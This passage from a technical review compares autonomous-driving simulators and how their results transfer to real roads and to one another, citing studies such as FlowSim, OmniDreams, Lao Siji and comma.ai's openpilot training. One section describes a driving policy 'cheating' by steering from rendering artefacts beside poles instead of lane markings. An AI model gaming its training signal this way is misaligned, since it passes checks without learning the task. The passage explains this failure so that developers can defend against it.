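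Measuring this gap fairly requires real and simulated scenes that match. *Quantifying the LiDAR Sim-to-Real Domain Shift* (2023) recorded lidar data and the GPS paths of all the vehicles on a race track, then replayed every run in a 3D model of the same track, using a simulated sensor that matched the real one. If a detector performs differently on the two sets, the difference can't come from the traffic.

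The comparison covered only the positions of the lidar points and left out return intensity, because the simulated intensity values had not been validated. A policy that uses intensity, for example to pick out lane paint on dark asphalt, would need a further test. A race track also lacks the pedestrians, hedges and parked cars that make city streets difficult.

### Comparing the planner's output

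A missed car may be parked on the far side of the road, where it doesn't affect the plan. Comparing plans accounts for this, because a missed object counts only if detecting it would have changed the plan.

In the DecoupleGS paper, Li and colleagues ran UniAD on real images and on copies from four simulators, including two other neural ones, OASim and RealEngine. They reported the average displacement error of UniAD's plans and the shortest time to collision.

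| Images given to UniAD | Displacement error | Shortest time to collision |
|---|---:|---:|
| Real | 0.76 m | 3.5 s |
| DecoupleGS | 0.82 m | 3.3 s |
| HUGSIM | 0.94 m | 2.8 s |
| OASim | 1.02 m | 2.9 s |
| RealEngine | 1.15 m | 2.4 s |

DecoupleGS comes closest to the real images on both measures, but the error doesn't directly measure how far the plan made on simulated images is from the one made on real images. It is presumably the distance from the path that the human driver took, since real images also have an error, of 0.76 metres. If UniAD planned 0.8 metres to the left of that path from the real image and 0.8 metres to the right from the simulated one, the errors would be equal, but the plans would be 1.6 metres apart. Given the averages in the table, the typical distance between the two plans could be anywhere from 0.06 to 1.58 metres.

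HUGSIM raised UniAD's error by 24% in this test but made almost no difference in *Model-Based Policy Adaptation for Closed-Loop End-to-End Autonomous Driving*. Li and colleagues chose complex scenes and difficult lighting, which could explain why the results differ. They were also testing their own simulator against its competitors, so an independent comparison on the same clips would be valuable.

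Wu, Marcos-Ramiro and colleagues (2026), in *FlowSim*, measured the distance between the plans directly. If p_k is the k-th point of the plan from real images and p̂_k the same point of the plan from simulated ones, the error is

ADE = (1/N) Σ_k ‖p̂_k − p_k‖.

UniAD's plans have six points, so N = 6. A simulator with no perception gap would score 0, however badly UniAD drives. The test covered two image-based simulators, SplatAD, which reconstructs a drive with Gaussian splatting, and DreamForge, which generates video. It used 3,858 frames from the 150 nuScenes validation drives.

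| Images given to UniAD | Detection overlap (0 to 1) | Distance between plans |
|---|---:|---:|
| SplatAD, after real earlier frames | 0.75 | 0.31 m |
| SplatAD, after rendered earlier frames | 0.55 | 0.61 m |
| DreamForge, 0.5 s after the last real frame | 0.65 | 0.30 m |
| DreamForge, 1.5 s after the last real frame | 0.38 | 0.99 m |

In the tests with real earlier frames, SplatAD is clearly better for detection, but the plans are equally close. A detector test alone would have favoured the reconstruction, even though it brought no benefit in planning.

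The second row of the table matters more for closed-loop testing, where every earlier frame is simulated. UniAD combines the current images with a memory of earlier ones, and the distance between the plans doubled when that memory also came from rendered images. A check that swaps only the current frame will therefore make the simulator look better than it is.

For comparison, Wu and colleagues also gave UniAD no new images, only its internal picture of the scene from half a second earlier, shifted to allow for the car's movement. The resulting plans were 0.62 metres from those it made from real images, about the same as with SplatAD's fully rendered images.

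Close agreement between plans on a straight road means little, as VAD's plans from blank images showed, so turns and scenes that require braking are better tests.

Averages can mislead here too. An average of 0.3 metres could come from 0.1 metres in 95% of frames and 4.1 metres in the other 5%, and those few frames may determine whether the car crashes.

Distance is also an imperfect guide to safety, since a half-metre deviation is harmless on an empty road but serious beside a cyclist. Cao, Hallgarten and colleagues (2025) compared 83 planners in *Pseudo-Simulation for Autonomous Driving* and found almost no correlation between their distance from the human path and their closed-loop scores. An extended version of PDMS correlated with those scores at 0.83, even when it was computed from a single plan per scene. It would therefore make sense to score both plans for each frame with a metric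 like PDMS and count how often a safe plan becomes unsafe, or the reverse.

### Training on simulated images and testing on real ones

The last approach reverses the direction by training a network on simulated images and measuring how well it works on real ones. This is a demanding test because the network is scored on real data, so the simulated images must be realistic enough for it to learn something useful from them.

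*NeuralSRender* (Lu, Liao and colleagues, 2026) evaluates a video model that makes CARLA footage look real. CARLA can export the depth, surface direction, base colour and material of every pixel, and the video model generates a realistic clip from these maps. Working from the maps should keep every car and kerb in place. The researchers trained one network to detect objects and another to label each pixel, using either CARLA's own footage or the video model's versions of the same scenes. They then tested both networks on real photographs without further training.

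AP50 is a detection score from 0 to 100 that counts a predicted box as correct if it overlaps the true box by at least half. The segmentation score is the average overlap between the predicted and true areas.

| Training footage | FVD | AP50 on nuImages | Segmentation on Cityscapes |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Raw CARLA | – | 35.1 | 32.4 |
| Translated using all the maps | 600 | 40.6 | 40.8 |
| Translated using base colour only | 669 | 38.1 | 37.6 |
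| Translated using edges only | 775 | 37.4 | 35.2 |
| Translated using depth only | 812 | 30.9 | 37.4 |

The full method improved both scores. Compared with raw CARLA footage, the depth-only version made detection worse but segmentation considerably better. This may be because the labels still come from CARLA. If the video model distorts a car, the detector learns from a box that no longer fits, while the labels for large areas of road and sky remain correct.

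FVD ranks the four translated versions in the same order as AP50, but not in the same order as segmentation. *DriveVLA-W0* (2025) also found a link between image scores and planning. It compared two driving models. The one that generated images with an FID of 4.6 then reached a PDMS of 85.6 out of 100, while the one with an FID of 9.8 reached 84.1. But the better model had also trained with a longer history of images and actions, which could have improved both its images and its planning. Two models are too few to separate these explanations.

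Training networks on simulated images shows that the images contain useful information, but not that a policy already trained on real images will respond to them normally. Training can also benefit from variety, even if individual images are wrong. Lu and colleagues give no score for the same networks trained on real photographs, so it is unclear how much of the gap remains. For a developer testing existing software, paired plans from difficult scenes deserve more weight, even though training on simulated images is the tougher test of the images themselves.

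### FlowSim: testing without images

All these measures assume that the simulator produces sensor data. FlowSim, which researchers at BMW and the Karlsruhe Institute of Technology published in October 2026, produces none. An end-to-end policy converts camera images into internal features, then uses those features to detect objects and plan. FlowSim predicts these features directly and passes them to the rest of the policy.

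For UniAD, the features form a grid that represents the scene from above. FlowSim takes the grid from an earlier real frame, shifts it to match the car's movement, and predicts what else has changed. It receives the map and the position, direction, size and speed of each road user, both now and in the earlier frame. During training, it learns to make its prediction Ẑ as close as possible to the features Z that UniAD's own image network produces from the real images:

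L = ‖Ẑ − Z‖₁.

FlowSim's main advantage is speed. With UniAD, it takes 0.04 seconds per step, compared with 0.13 seconds for SplatAD and a minute and a half for DreamForge. FlowSim also avoids the slow drift of generated video, because it can predict up to four seconds ahead in one step from a real frame.

FlowSim's accuracy depends on how far ahead it predicts. At half a second, the policy's plans are 0.53 metres from the real ones with FlowSim, worse than the 0.30 metres with DreamForge. At four seconds, the distance is 0.66 metres with FlowSim and 0.99 metres with DreamForge. SplatAD renders recorded moments instead of predicting, so its distance stays at 0.61 metres with fully rendered images. With a second policy, TransFuser, FlowSim did better than OmniRe, a reconstruction-based simulator, at 0.38 metres against 0.61 for the nearest frame.

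These figures come from recorded drives, and FlowSim received the true positions of all road users. Wu and colleagues demonstrate one situation that never happened, in which a car that had stopped at a red light drives on instead. The results look plausible over 5.5 seconds, but there are no real features to compare them with.

FlowSim cannot test the part of the policy that processes the images. Suppose a child in dark clothing steps out at dusk, and UniAD's image network would miss the child. FlowSim receives the child's position and size but not the clothing or lighting, so it will probably predict the features of an ordinary, visible pedestrian. The policy then brakes, and the test records a pass. FlowSim can learn the image network's regular mistakes, but its training favours typical results over rare misses. Low sun, a dirty lens and an unusual vehicle are difficult to test for the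 same reason.

FlowSim is also tied to one version of the image network, so if a developer retrains that network for a new release, FlowSim has to learn the new features before it can test the release. It is therefore best suited to testing many versions of a planner that share an image network. Camera-based tests are still needed for everything the planner relies on that network to detect.

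## Comparing results across simulators

A policy can plan nearly the same path from two sets of images and still crash with only one of them, because small differences build up over a drive. Testers therefore also need to compare the results of whole drives. Real drives that match a simulation case by case are scarce and expensive, so researchers often compare one simulator with another instead. Two simulators can agree on:

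- scores: a policy that crashes in 5% of runs in one simulator also crashes in about 5% in the other
- ranking: both simulators put a set of policies in the same order, from best to worst
- failures: a policy that crashes in a particular scene in one simulator also crashes in that scene in the other

Three policies might crash in 2, 4 and 6 of 100 scenes in one simulator, and in 12, 14 and 16 of the same scenes in another. Their ranking would be the same, but their crash rates would differ. A policy could also crash in five scenes in each simulator, with no scene in common. A developer choosing between two software releases needs only the ranking to hold. Someone estimating a crash rate also needs the rates to match, and an engineer fixing a fault needs the individual failures to be reliable.

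Spearman's rank correlation measures how well two rankings agree. If d is the difference between a policy's two ranks and n is the number of policies,

ρ = 1 − 6 Σ d² / (n(n² − 1)).

The rank correlation ρ is 1 for identical rankings, around 0 for unrelated ones and −1 for reversed ones. A rough 95% interval is tanh(artanh ρ ± 1.96/√(n − 3)), where n is the number of policies. This interval is very wide for a handful of policies. A correlation of 0.90 has an interval of 0.53 to 0.98 with eight policies, and 0.76 to 0.96 with twenty.

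### Four policies in NuRec and OmniDreams

*NVIDIA OmniDreams* compares the results of four policies run in AlpaSim with images from NuRec, NVIDIA's reconstruction-based renderer, and with images from OmniDreams. The traffic and physics programs and the starting positions stayed the same, so differences in the results should come from the images. The runs lasted 20 seconds each and covered 501 scenes for which NVIDIA had both a reconstruction and a suitable map.

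NVIDIA compared four policies in OmniDreams and NuRec. It had built one from the OmniDreams network, and the other three were Alpamayo 1.5 with four cameras, with two front cameras and with one. When NVIDIA added up collisions and departures from the road, the policies ranked in the same order in both simulators. The OmniDreams policy did best, followed by Alpamayo with four, two and one cameras. NVIDIA treats NuRec as a reference for real driving near the recorded path, so it takes the matching order as "direct evidence" that OmniDreams is a faithful proxy for the real world when comparing policies.

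The ranking could match NuRec's by luck. Three of the four policies are the same network with different numbers of cameras, and almost any usable simulator should show that it drives worse when it sees less. Given that order, only the OmniDreams policy's place in the ranking is uncertain. It has four possible positions, so a random placement would match NuRec's ranking 25% of the time. The chance would be about 4% if all 24 possible orders of the four policies were equally likely.

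Even the policy's first place is doubtful evidence, because the policy and the simulator were developed from the same video network. The policy may therefore interpret OmniDreams's images more easily than Alpamayo does, which would help it rank first there. Since it also ranks first in NuRec, the two rankings could agree merely because of the shared network. An unrelated policy that does well in NuRec would be a better test.

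The policies also differ more than two releases of the same software usually would. With 501 scenes, an incident rate of 5% means about 25 incidents, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 3% to 7%. The test separates a one-camera policy from a four-camera one, but a developer can't rely on it to detect a drop from 5.0% to 4.5% between releases.

Comparing incidents scene by scene could reveal more than comparing the rankings. If a policy had an incident in 40 of the 501 scenes with each simulator's images, and the two sets of incidents were unrelated, about three scenes would be in both sets by chance (40 × 40 / 501). An overlap of 30 would be strong evidence that OmniDreams reproduces the failures found in NuRec. NVIDIA could calculate the actual overlap from its existing runs.

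NVIDIA's inference from NuRec to the real world is harder to defend. Both sets of runs use AlpaSim's model of the car, so if its brakes are stronger than real ones, every policy will stop too easily in both simulators and the comparison won't reveal the error. The comparison also counts incidents only within 4 metres of the recorded path, whereas OmniDreams is supposed to be most useful farther from it. The experiment supports the narrower conclusion that four policies with clearly different abilities kept the same ranking near the recorded path when the images changed.

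### Moving policies without retraining them

A ranking is more informative when the policies come from different developers and testers move them between simulators without retraining. *Learning to Drive in a Day* (2026), from the research group KE:SAI, introduced a small policy for this kind of use, py123d_garage v0.2, which has 68 million parameters and drives from a front camera. KE:SAI ran the same weights on six benchmarks, whereas earlier fully open driving models either used a single benchmark or needed separately tuned weights for each.

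KE:SAI tried to keep the policy from relying on cues that may fail in a new simulator. Target points, which mark the route 40, 60 and 80 metres ahead, are one such cue. A policy that simply steers towards them will leave the road if a simulator places one off the road. In the last stage of training, KE:SAI dropped each point with a probability of 91%, so about three-quarters of the samples (0.91³) had no target points. It reports that the policy does about as well on each benchmark as the best published policy trained only to imitate human drivers. That is encouraging, but it doesn't show whether the six benchmarks would rank the same policies in the same order.

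In *Lao Siji*, Gao, Liu and colleagues (2026) compared py123d_garage with several other policies on four benchmarks. Their own policy, also called Lao Siji, builds on openpilot, an open-source driver-assistance model that keeps its lane and follows the car ahead but can't turn at junctions. They retrained 5% of its parameters, partly on situations that arose from its own driving in AlpaSim. The policy came third in NVIDIA's 2026 AlpaSim challenge. They then tested it, without further training, in HUGSIM and in Odyssey, a simulator with 100 urban routes rebuilt from recorded drives in four cities. They also ran the open-loop test NAVSIM. *LaWanle*, the same group's study of turning, adds scores for Alpamayo 1.5.

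The table gives each policy's score, with its rank in brackets. The scales differ, so only the ranks are comparable across columns.

| Policy | AlpaSim | HUGSIM | Odyssey | NAVSIM (PDMS) |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Lao Siji | 0.907 (1) | 0.460 (2) | 49.4 (2) | 88.5 (5) |
| py123d_garage | 0.774 (2) | 0.457 (3) | 55.2 (1) | 88.6 (4) |
| Alpamayo 1.5 | 0.610 (3) | 0.329 (4) | 19.4 (5) | – |
| openpilot | 0.377 (4) | 0.182 (8) | 11.2 (7) | 82.0 (6) |
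| DrivoR | 0.349 (5) | 0.322 (6) | 24.4 (4) | 93.7 (1) |
| WA-JEPA | 0.331 (6) | 0.461 (1) | 36.2 (3) | 91.7 (2) |
| AutoVLA | 0.185 (7) | 0.280 (7) | 13.6 (6) | 89.5 (3) |
| UniAD | 0.119 (8) | 0.327 (5) | 4.6 (8) | – |

WA-JEPA, a planner based on a world model, ranks first in HUGSIM, third in Odyssey and sixth in AlpaSim. Openpilot ranks fourth in AlpaSim but last in HUGSIM, where it often stalls before reaching the goal. DrivoR, which chooses between candidate paths, leads on NAVSIM but ranks no higher than fourth in closed-loop tests. Lao Siji ranks first only in AlpaSim, although the top three scores in HUGSIM are too close to separate.

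The rank correlation is 0.71 between HUGSIM and Odyssey and 0.69 between AlpaSim and Odyssey, but only 0.36 between AlpaSim and HUGSIM. The interval for the AlpaSim–HUGSIM correlation is about −0.5 to 0.85, and leaving out openpilot alone raises the correlation to 0.50. Large differences are more consistent across simulators than the full ranking. Lao Siji and py123d_garage beat Alpamayo 1.5, openpilot, DrivoR, AutoVLA and UniAD in all three simulators.

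Training in AlpaSim partly explains how planners rank there. The four planners that had never trained in it failed at least half of its scenes, and Gao and colleagues caution that their scores reflect the unfamiliar simulator as much as their planning. They class py123d_garage as trained in closed loop, whereas KE:SAI describes its training as pure imitation. Either way, py123d_garage had an advantage because its training data included about seven hours from AlpaSim's training scenes. Odyssey isn't entirely new to Lao Siji either, because 68 of the 100 routes share recordings with Lao Siji's training data.

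### What else changes with the simulator

Two tests can use the same policy weights and still test different systems. Lao Siji's lead over py123d_garage in AlpaSim comes from a rule-based program that converts Lao Siji's plans into speeds and keeps the vehicle at a distance from the car ahead. When Gao, Liu and colleagues sent both policies' plans straight to AlpaSim's controller, the scores were 0.785 and 0.774, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

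Navigation inputs also affect scores. In the *LaWanle* tests, Gao and colleagues also ran an earlier version of py123d_garage, trained without target points. It scored 30.7 on Odyssey, compared with 55.2 for the later version, and would rank behind Lao Siji and WA-JEPA. Odyssey's route points often lie outside the lane, so a policy that relies on them too heavily will also do worse there than in a simulator with accurate route points.

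Some policies need camera views that a simulator can't fully supply. When UniAD ran in Odyssey, up to 62% of a rear view was black. Settings can also affect the score. In AlpaSim, UniAD scored 0.119 with its ego-status network switched off, as in HUGSIM's own set-up, and 0.213 with it on. A low score in a new simulator may therefore reflect how the testers connected the policy to it.

The simulators also score driving differently. AlpaSim gives a run zero if the car causes a collision or leaves the road. HUGSIM ends the run at a collision, while Odyssey lets it continue, which favours policies that finish the route. HUGSIM adds scripted vehicles to 81% of its scenarios, and in a quarter of all scenarios one of them is scripted to try to hit the ego vehicle. The recorded human drive scores 0.88 in the scenarios without added vehicles but only 0.15 in those with them, because it can't react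 to them. A policy that avoids attacking vehicles well but turns badly could rank high in HUGSIM and low in AlpaSim even if both simulators were perfectly realistic.

### The same manoeuvre in three simulators

*LaWanle* removes part of this problem by scoring only ordinary left and right turns, 269 in all, under nearly the same pass rule in each simulator, though the junctions still differ.

| Policy | Turns passed, AlpaSim | HUGSIM | Odyssey |
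|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Policy built on openpilot | 75.9% | 46.6% | 56.4% |
| Alpamayo 1.5 | 66.0% | 41.9% | 28.2% |
| py123d_garage | 54.2% | 51.3% | 40.6% |
| AutoVLA | 18.6% | 41.9% | 12.9% |
| DrivoR | 13.2% | 54.3% | 37.8% |
| WA-JEPA | 8.9% | 68.1% | 33.3% |
| UniAD | 4.3% | 57.1% | 9.2% |

AlpaSim and HUGSIM produce nearly opposite rankings, with a rank correlation of about −0.75. The interval runs from −0.96 to roughly 0, and HUGSIM's 99 turns come from only 22 places, so a true reversal is far from certain, but strong agreement between these two sets of turns looks very unlikely.

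The main pattern is that policies do better in the simulator their developers used. Developers trained five of the policies, or reported results for them, in one of the simulators, and these policies pass an average of 64% of the turns there, against 36% elsewhere. That simulator is AlpaSim for three of the five and HUGSIM for the other two, so the correlation partly measures which simulator each developer worked with. Selection alone can produce such an advantage. A developer who tries twenty versions of a policy in HUGSIM and publishes the best one has fitted it to HUGSIM, even without training it on HUGSIM images.

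What happens before the turn also affects the results. In HUGSIM, the car starts shortly before the junction, whereas in Odyssey an earlier mistake can end the run, and the six released policies never reached 16–40% of the turns. WA-JEPA passed 70% of the turns it reached in HUGSIM and 10% of those it reached in AlpaSim, so failure to reach the turns doesn't explain its results.

WA-JEPA's failures suggest how one fault can produce such different scores. It follows the road and largely ignores the navigation command. At T-junctions, changing the command from left to right moved the end of its plan by less than one degree. In Odyssey, it took the correct exit at 86% of junctions with only one possible exit, but at only 65% of junctions with more than one. A set of scenes with few junctions of the second kind would therefore miss much of the fault.

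The type of failure carries over from one simulator to another better than the pass rate does. WA-JEPA and DrivoR most often miss the turn in both AlpaSim and HUGSIM, Alpamayo 1.5 most often stalls in both, and UniAD most often leaves the road in all three simulators. An engineer looking for a policy's main weakness could therefore learn something useful from a simulator whose pass rate is unreliable.

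These results don't show whether a policy fails at the same junctions in two simulators, because each simulator has different junctions. That comparison would also need a baseline for how much results vary within one simulator. Gao and colleagues ran each HUGSIM turn from eight slightly different starting positions. Most policies passed from some positions and failed from others on 23–41% of the turns, and AutoVLA did so on 69%. If a small change in starting position can change the result within one simulator, a single disagreement between two simulators is weak evidence that either is wrong.

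The effect of the controller swap described earlier depends on the car's heading. With Odyssey's controller, the policy drove all 12 selected turns cleanly. With a controller like AlpaSim's, it drove 6 cleanly and cut the corner on some of the others. But after the researchers rotated the car 4 degrees towards the outside of the turn, the AlpaSim-style controller did better, with 9 clean turns to 5 for Odyssey's. The AlpaSim-style controller carries out more of each correction that the policy plans, which helps when the car is running wide but can make it cut the corner when it is already turning enough. Because neither controller is easier in every case, adding a constant to the scores couldn't correct for the difference.

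### Earlier disagreements

Simulators gave conflicting results in this way long before they used generated images. *Digital Twins Are Not Monozygotic* (Borg, Ben Abdessalem and colleagues, 2020) tested PeVi, a system that warns the driver about pedestrians, in two commercial simulators, PreScan and Pro-SiVIC. In the deliberately simple test scene, a car drives down a straight street and a pedestrian crosses from the right. A search program varied the car's speed and the pedestrian's starting position, direction and speed to find collisions and near misses.

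The search found dangerous situations in both simulators, but the safety violations and the movement of the cars and pedestrians differed between them. The only consistent diagnosis was that PeVi was likely to violate its safety requirement when the car travelled faster than 72 km/h. An engineer using one simulator might have blamed a pedestrian's angle or walking speed for failures that weren't reproduced in the other.

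PeVi missed about one in five messages from Pro-SiVIC because it couldn't process them fast enough. Borg and colleagues ran each Pro-SiVIC scenario 20 times and used the most common result, so that the lost messages wouldn't distort the comparison. They recommend testing in several simulators and choosing measures that depend less on a simulator's internal workings.

Sorokin, Biagiola and Stocco describe a similar problem in *Simulator Ensembles for Trustworthy Autonomous Driving Systems Testing* (2025). The same lane-keeping system followed clearly different paths on the same road in three simulators. Possible causes include bugs, timing problems between the simulator and the test program, and results that vary from run to run. Lambertenghi and colleagues cite both studies in their mapping and distinguish run-to-run variation from the sim-to-real gap, which can exist even when a simulator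 gives the same result every time.

If a vehicle passes a test in one simulator and fails the same test in another, at least one simulator must be wrong about what would happen on the road. Matching results don't show that either is right, because both simulators may have the same error. It makes sense to first investigate failures that appear in both, but ignoring those that appear in only one could mean missing a real fault.

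### How far NAVSIM's cheaper scores can be trusted

Closed-loop runs are slow, so a developer may hope to rank policies with NAVSIM alone. *Do Open-Loop Metrics Predict Closed-Loop Driving?* reports a correlation of 0.90 between NAVSIM and Bench2Drive scores across eight methods. Only 3 of the 28 pairs of methods change order between the two benchmarks. By contrast, distance from the human path had a statistically insignificant correlation of −0.36 with the closed-loop score across seven methods.

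The components of PDMS differ a lot in how well they correlate with the closed-loop score, from 0.83 for progress to 0.71 for staying on the road, 0.59 for time to collision and 0.45 for avoiding collisions. All eight methods scored between 97.8 and 99.5 on collisions, so there was little difference to rank them by. Multiplying only the scores for collisions, staying on the road and progress gives a correlation of 0.90, the same as the full PDMS. NAVSIM may therefore predict a policy's overall score much better than its collisions, which is a reason for caution if a developer cares mainly about safety.

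SafeDrive, one of the eight methods, has the best collision score on NAVSIM but drops from third overall there to fifth on Bench2Drive. The paper attributes this drop to cautious driving, which Bench2Drive can penalize as too slow, but that is probably not the cause. The paper also states that the version of the Bench2Drive score used for these eight methods leaves out the penalty for slow driving. In addition, SafeDrive makes more progress on NAVSIM than VADv2 and Hydra-NeXt, the two methods that move ahead of it on Bench2Drive.

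The results are much less favourable in Gao, Liu and colleagues' comparison. Across the six policies with a NAVSIM score, NAVSIM's rank correlation is 0.31 with HUGSIM, 0.09 with Odyssey and −0.6 with AlpaSim. Gao and colleagues chose not to calculate these correlations because six policies are few and two of them had been trained for AlpaSim. The figures are therefore poor estimates for other policies.

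A difference in training could explain the contrast. The Bench2Drive comparison uses published scores and notes that a method's training data may differ between the benchmarks. If developers trained each method separately for both, the correlation of 0.90 would show that good methods tend to do well on both benchmarks when trained for each, but not that one finished policy keeps its rank when it moves between them. A developer testing a finished policy needs to know whether its rank will hold, and the evidence that NAVSIM predicts this is weak. NAVSIM is still a reasonable way to discard poor versions before testing the rest in closed loop.

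### How to compare two simulators

A useful comparison would follow these steps:

1. Choose at least ten policies, and preferably twenty, from different developers. Include some that are close in ability, and leave out any that developers trained or selected in either simulator.
2. Use the same scenes, cameras, planning rate, navigation instructions, vehicle model and scoring rules. To check the vehicle model, send both simulators the same list of steering and braking commands and confirm that the car ends up in the same place.
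3. Change one part, such as the source of the images. Restore it before changing another, such as the controller.
4. Run each scene several times, with different random noise and slightly different starting positions.
5. Compare the results scene by scene as well as on average.
6. Report the rank correlation with an interval.

The repeated runs provide the baseline for step 5. Suppose a policy crashes in 50 scenes in NuRec, and a second set of NuRec runs reproduces 40 of those crashes. If OmniDreams reproduces 38 of them, the new images have changed little. If it reproduces only 15, the images have changed many outcomes, even if its total is also 50 crashes.

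To calculate the interval, the tester can draw a new set of scenes at random from the original set, allowing repeats and keeping the same size, then recalculate both rankings and their correlation. The tester repeats the whole process thousands of times. The middle 95% of the results show how much the correlation depends on the choice of scenes. They don't show how much it depends on the choice of policies, which the formula at the start of this section roughly covers, so it makes sense to report both.

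NVIDIA's experiment would be a good starting point because it already changes only the images. Running eight policies through the 501 scenes for 20 seconds each would be about 22 hours of simulated driving. On one GB300 chip, the four-camera version of OmniDreams runs at 40% of real time, so generating the images would take about 56 hours, or about 12 days for five repeats. Finding eight unrelated policies that can all drive with the same cameras would be harder.

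## Training in simulation and driving on real roads

Developers also use simulators to train driving policies for real roads. Sim-to-real transfer is how well a policy trained in simulation works on real roads, or how far a simulated result holds there. The policy adapts to how the simulated streets look and how the simulated car handles, and both are different outside the simulator.

### Two early answers

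*Driving Policy Transfer via Modularity and Abstraction* (Müller, Koltun and colleagues, 2018) describes a system that shields the driving policy from differences in appearance and vehicle handling between simulation and the road. A separate network labels every pixel of the camera image as "road" or "not road". The policy receives only this map and a command such as "turn left", and chooses the directions of two waypoints, 5 and 20 metres ahead. A simple controller converts these waypoints into steering and throttle. The labelling removes most of the effect of snow, shadows and road texture, and the controller deals with the vehicle's handling.

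The policy learned in CARLA from 28 hours of driving by a scripted expert, while the labelling network learned from photographs of real streets. CARLA could have supplied perfect labels, but the policy was trained on the network's output, including its mistakes. Its training therefore included ragged road edges before it was used on real roads.

Müller and colleagues then put the policy in a 1/5-scale truck without retraining it. It completed all 11 short drives of 10–50 metres, while the best policy working directly from colour images completed 3. On three longer routes, 2.8 km in total, the truck missed 4 of 23 turns at the first attempt and needed human intervention once, when it got stuck on a kerb. The map of road pixels leaves out lane markings and traffic lights, so the trials covered little more than following a road and turning.

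In domain randomization, the developer varies the simulator so widely that the policy can handle the real world as one more variation. Müller and colleagues tried this with colour images and 12 kinds of weather. It helped in simulated weather that was absent from the policy's training, but the truck still drove poorly. This was a weak test of the method, because they couldn't vary the textures of roads and buildings in CARLA.

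Bewley, Rigley and colleagues (2018), in *Learning to Drive from Simulation without Real World Labels*, used image translation. They trained two encoders, E_sim for simulated images and E_real for real ones, to produce the same kind of internal code. Two decoders, G_sim and G_real, turn a code back into an image of either kind. The steering network C works from the code. In simulation, training reduces its error against the expert's steering c:

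L_control = |C(E_sim(X_sim)) − c|.

The real images had no steering labels. They affect training through other rules, one of which is that a real image translated into a simulated one and back should come out unchanged:

X_real ≈ G_real(E_sim(G_sim(E_real(X_real)))).

Together, these rules encourage a left-hand bend to have a similar code in simulation and on real roads, so that steering learned on simulated bends also works on real ones.

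Bewley and colleagues tested the policy in a real car on a 250-metre private lane, at 10 km/h with no other traffic. The car drove 3 km, or 12 lengths of the lane, without the safety driver intervening. The researchers also scored the policy and five alternatives on recorded real images. The steering scale in the table runs from −1 to 1, and the balanced error gives sharp and gentle steering equal weight.

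| Policy | Steering error | Balanced error | Distance per intervention |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Always drives straight | 0.019 | 0.093 | 23 m |
| Trained in simulation, no adaptation | 0.265 | 0.272 | 9 m |
| Real images translated while driving | 0.261 | 0.234 | 10 m |
| Trained on translated simulated images | 0.059 | 0.045 | 28 m |
| Internal features aligned, no translation | 0.032 | 0.071 | 15 m |
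| Full method | 0.081 | 0.087 | None in 3 km |

Driving straight has the lowest steering error because the lane is mostly straight. The balanced error is meant to correct for this, but the full method still does worse on it than two policies that lasted less than 30 metres. A developer who chose by either score would have discarded the full method, which was the only policy that could drive the lane.

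The policy also followed lanes on side streets in Cambridge when they were clear of traffic, but it could usually drive there only if the translation was correct. When the translator rendered a car as footpath, the policy needed an intervention.

### How comma.ai trains openpilot

Comma.ai develops openpilot, the driver-assistance software, and trains it on recordings from its users' cars. A policy that only imitates these recordings doesn't learn to recover from its own errors. In *Learning to Drive from a World Model*, Goff, Hogan and colleagues (2025) therefore let the policy drive in a simulator during training, so that its actions determine what it sees next. They describe two simulators for this.

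The first, a reprojective simulator, takes a recorded image and an estimate of each pixel's distance, then redraws the scene from a slightly different camera position. It puts the camera exactly where the developer asks, but the rest of the scene is frozen, so a driver in the next lane won't react if the car swerves. Errors in the distance estimates distort the image, and reflections and lights look wrong at night. To limit these artefacts, comma.ai usually keeps the camera within 4 metres of its recorded position.

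A more serious problem is that the artefacts can give away the right answer. Suppose the simulated camera moves s metres to the left. In the image, a pole at distance d₁ moves right by f·s/d₁ pixels, where f is the focal length in pixels. A wall behind it, at distance d₂, moves by only f·s/d₂. The pole therefore uncovers a strip of wall on its left side with a width of

w = f·s·(1/d₁ − 1/d₂).

Suppose a simulated car strays half a metre sideways when there is a pole 10 metres ahead and a wall 30 metres ahead. In a camera with a focal length of 1,000 pixels, this uncovers a strip of wall 33 pixels wide beside the pole. If no earlier image shows that part of the wall, the simulator has to guess what it looks like, and the result may look smeared. The width of the smear is proportional to how far the car has strayed, and the smear is on the side of the pole towards which the car has moved. A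 policy can learn to steer right whenever there is a smear to the left of a pole, without using the lane markings. Real camera images don't contain these smears, so the same policy may let the car drift on a real road.

Goff and colleagues call this cheating. According to the release notes for *openpilot 0.11*, the only ways to prevent it in a hand-coded simulator are to add more rules to the simulator or restrict the information the policy can use. Each attempt to improve the policy risked more cheating, which held back development.

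The second simulator is a video world model. The version used for openpilot 0.11 has two billion parameters and was trained on 2.5 million minutes (about 42,000 hours) of driving. It allows much larger speed changes than the reprojective simulator.

Training also needs a correct action for each simulated moment. The recording shows what the human did from the middle of the lane, but not what to do half a metre to the left. Earlier versions of openpilot used a hand-tuned optimizer to compute a path back to the middle. The world model replaces the optimizer with a second output, trained on human paths, that gives the path the car should take. By itself, this output would have the same weakness as any model that imitates human driving.

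The solution is to show the world model some real frames from later in the recording, which Goff and colleagues call future anchoring. Since the model knows where the car ends up, it can generate images and a path that lead there from wherever the car has strayed. In openpilot 0.11, training works like this:

1. The world model receives two seconds of recorded driving and one second from later in the same drive.
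2. The policy chooses its steering and acceleration from past frames only. The program adds errors such as steering delays, a form of domain randomization applied to the car.
3. The world model generates the next frame from the car's new position and proposes an action that leads towards the recorded future.
4. Training adjusts the policy to match the proposed action.
5. Steps 2 to 4 repeat for up to seven seconds of simulated driving.

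Because the policy never sees the later frames, it has to learn to recover from the camera images available on the road.

Future anchoring would be harmful in a safety test. In one of comma.ai's examples, the world model turns a traffic light green to match the recorded future. This is acceptable in training, where the world model only has to provide a sensible path to learn from, but in a test it could hide a red-light violation, the same risk as with GAIA-2.

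### What openpilot shows on the road

Many of comma.ai's published tests are simulated. In one, the developers move the car a metre to the side and let the driving model steer back. In another, they start the driving model at different speeds on an empty highway to see whether it settles at a reasonable speed. They also check the world model with a separate network that measures whether the generated view moves as far as they commanded.

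People drive with the resulting software, which is the stronger evidence of transfer. In *openpilot 0.10*, released in 2025, the world model supplied the correct actions, but the images still came from the reprojective simulator. In version 0.11, released in 2026, the world model supplied both. The company believes version 0.11 is the first robotics software shipped to real users after training entirely in a learned simulation.

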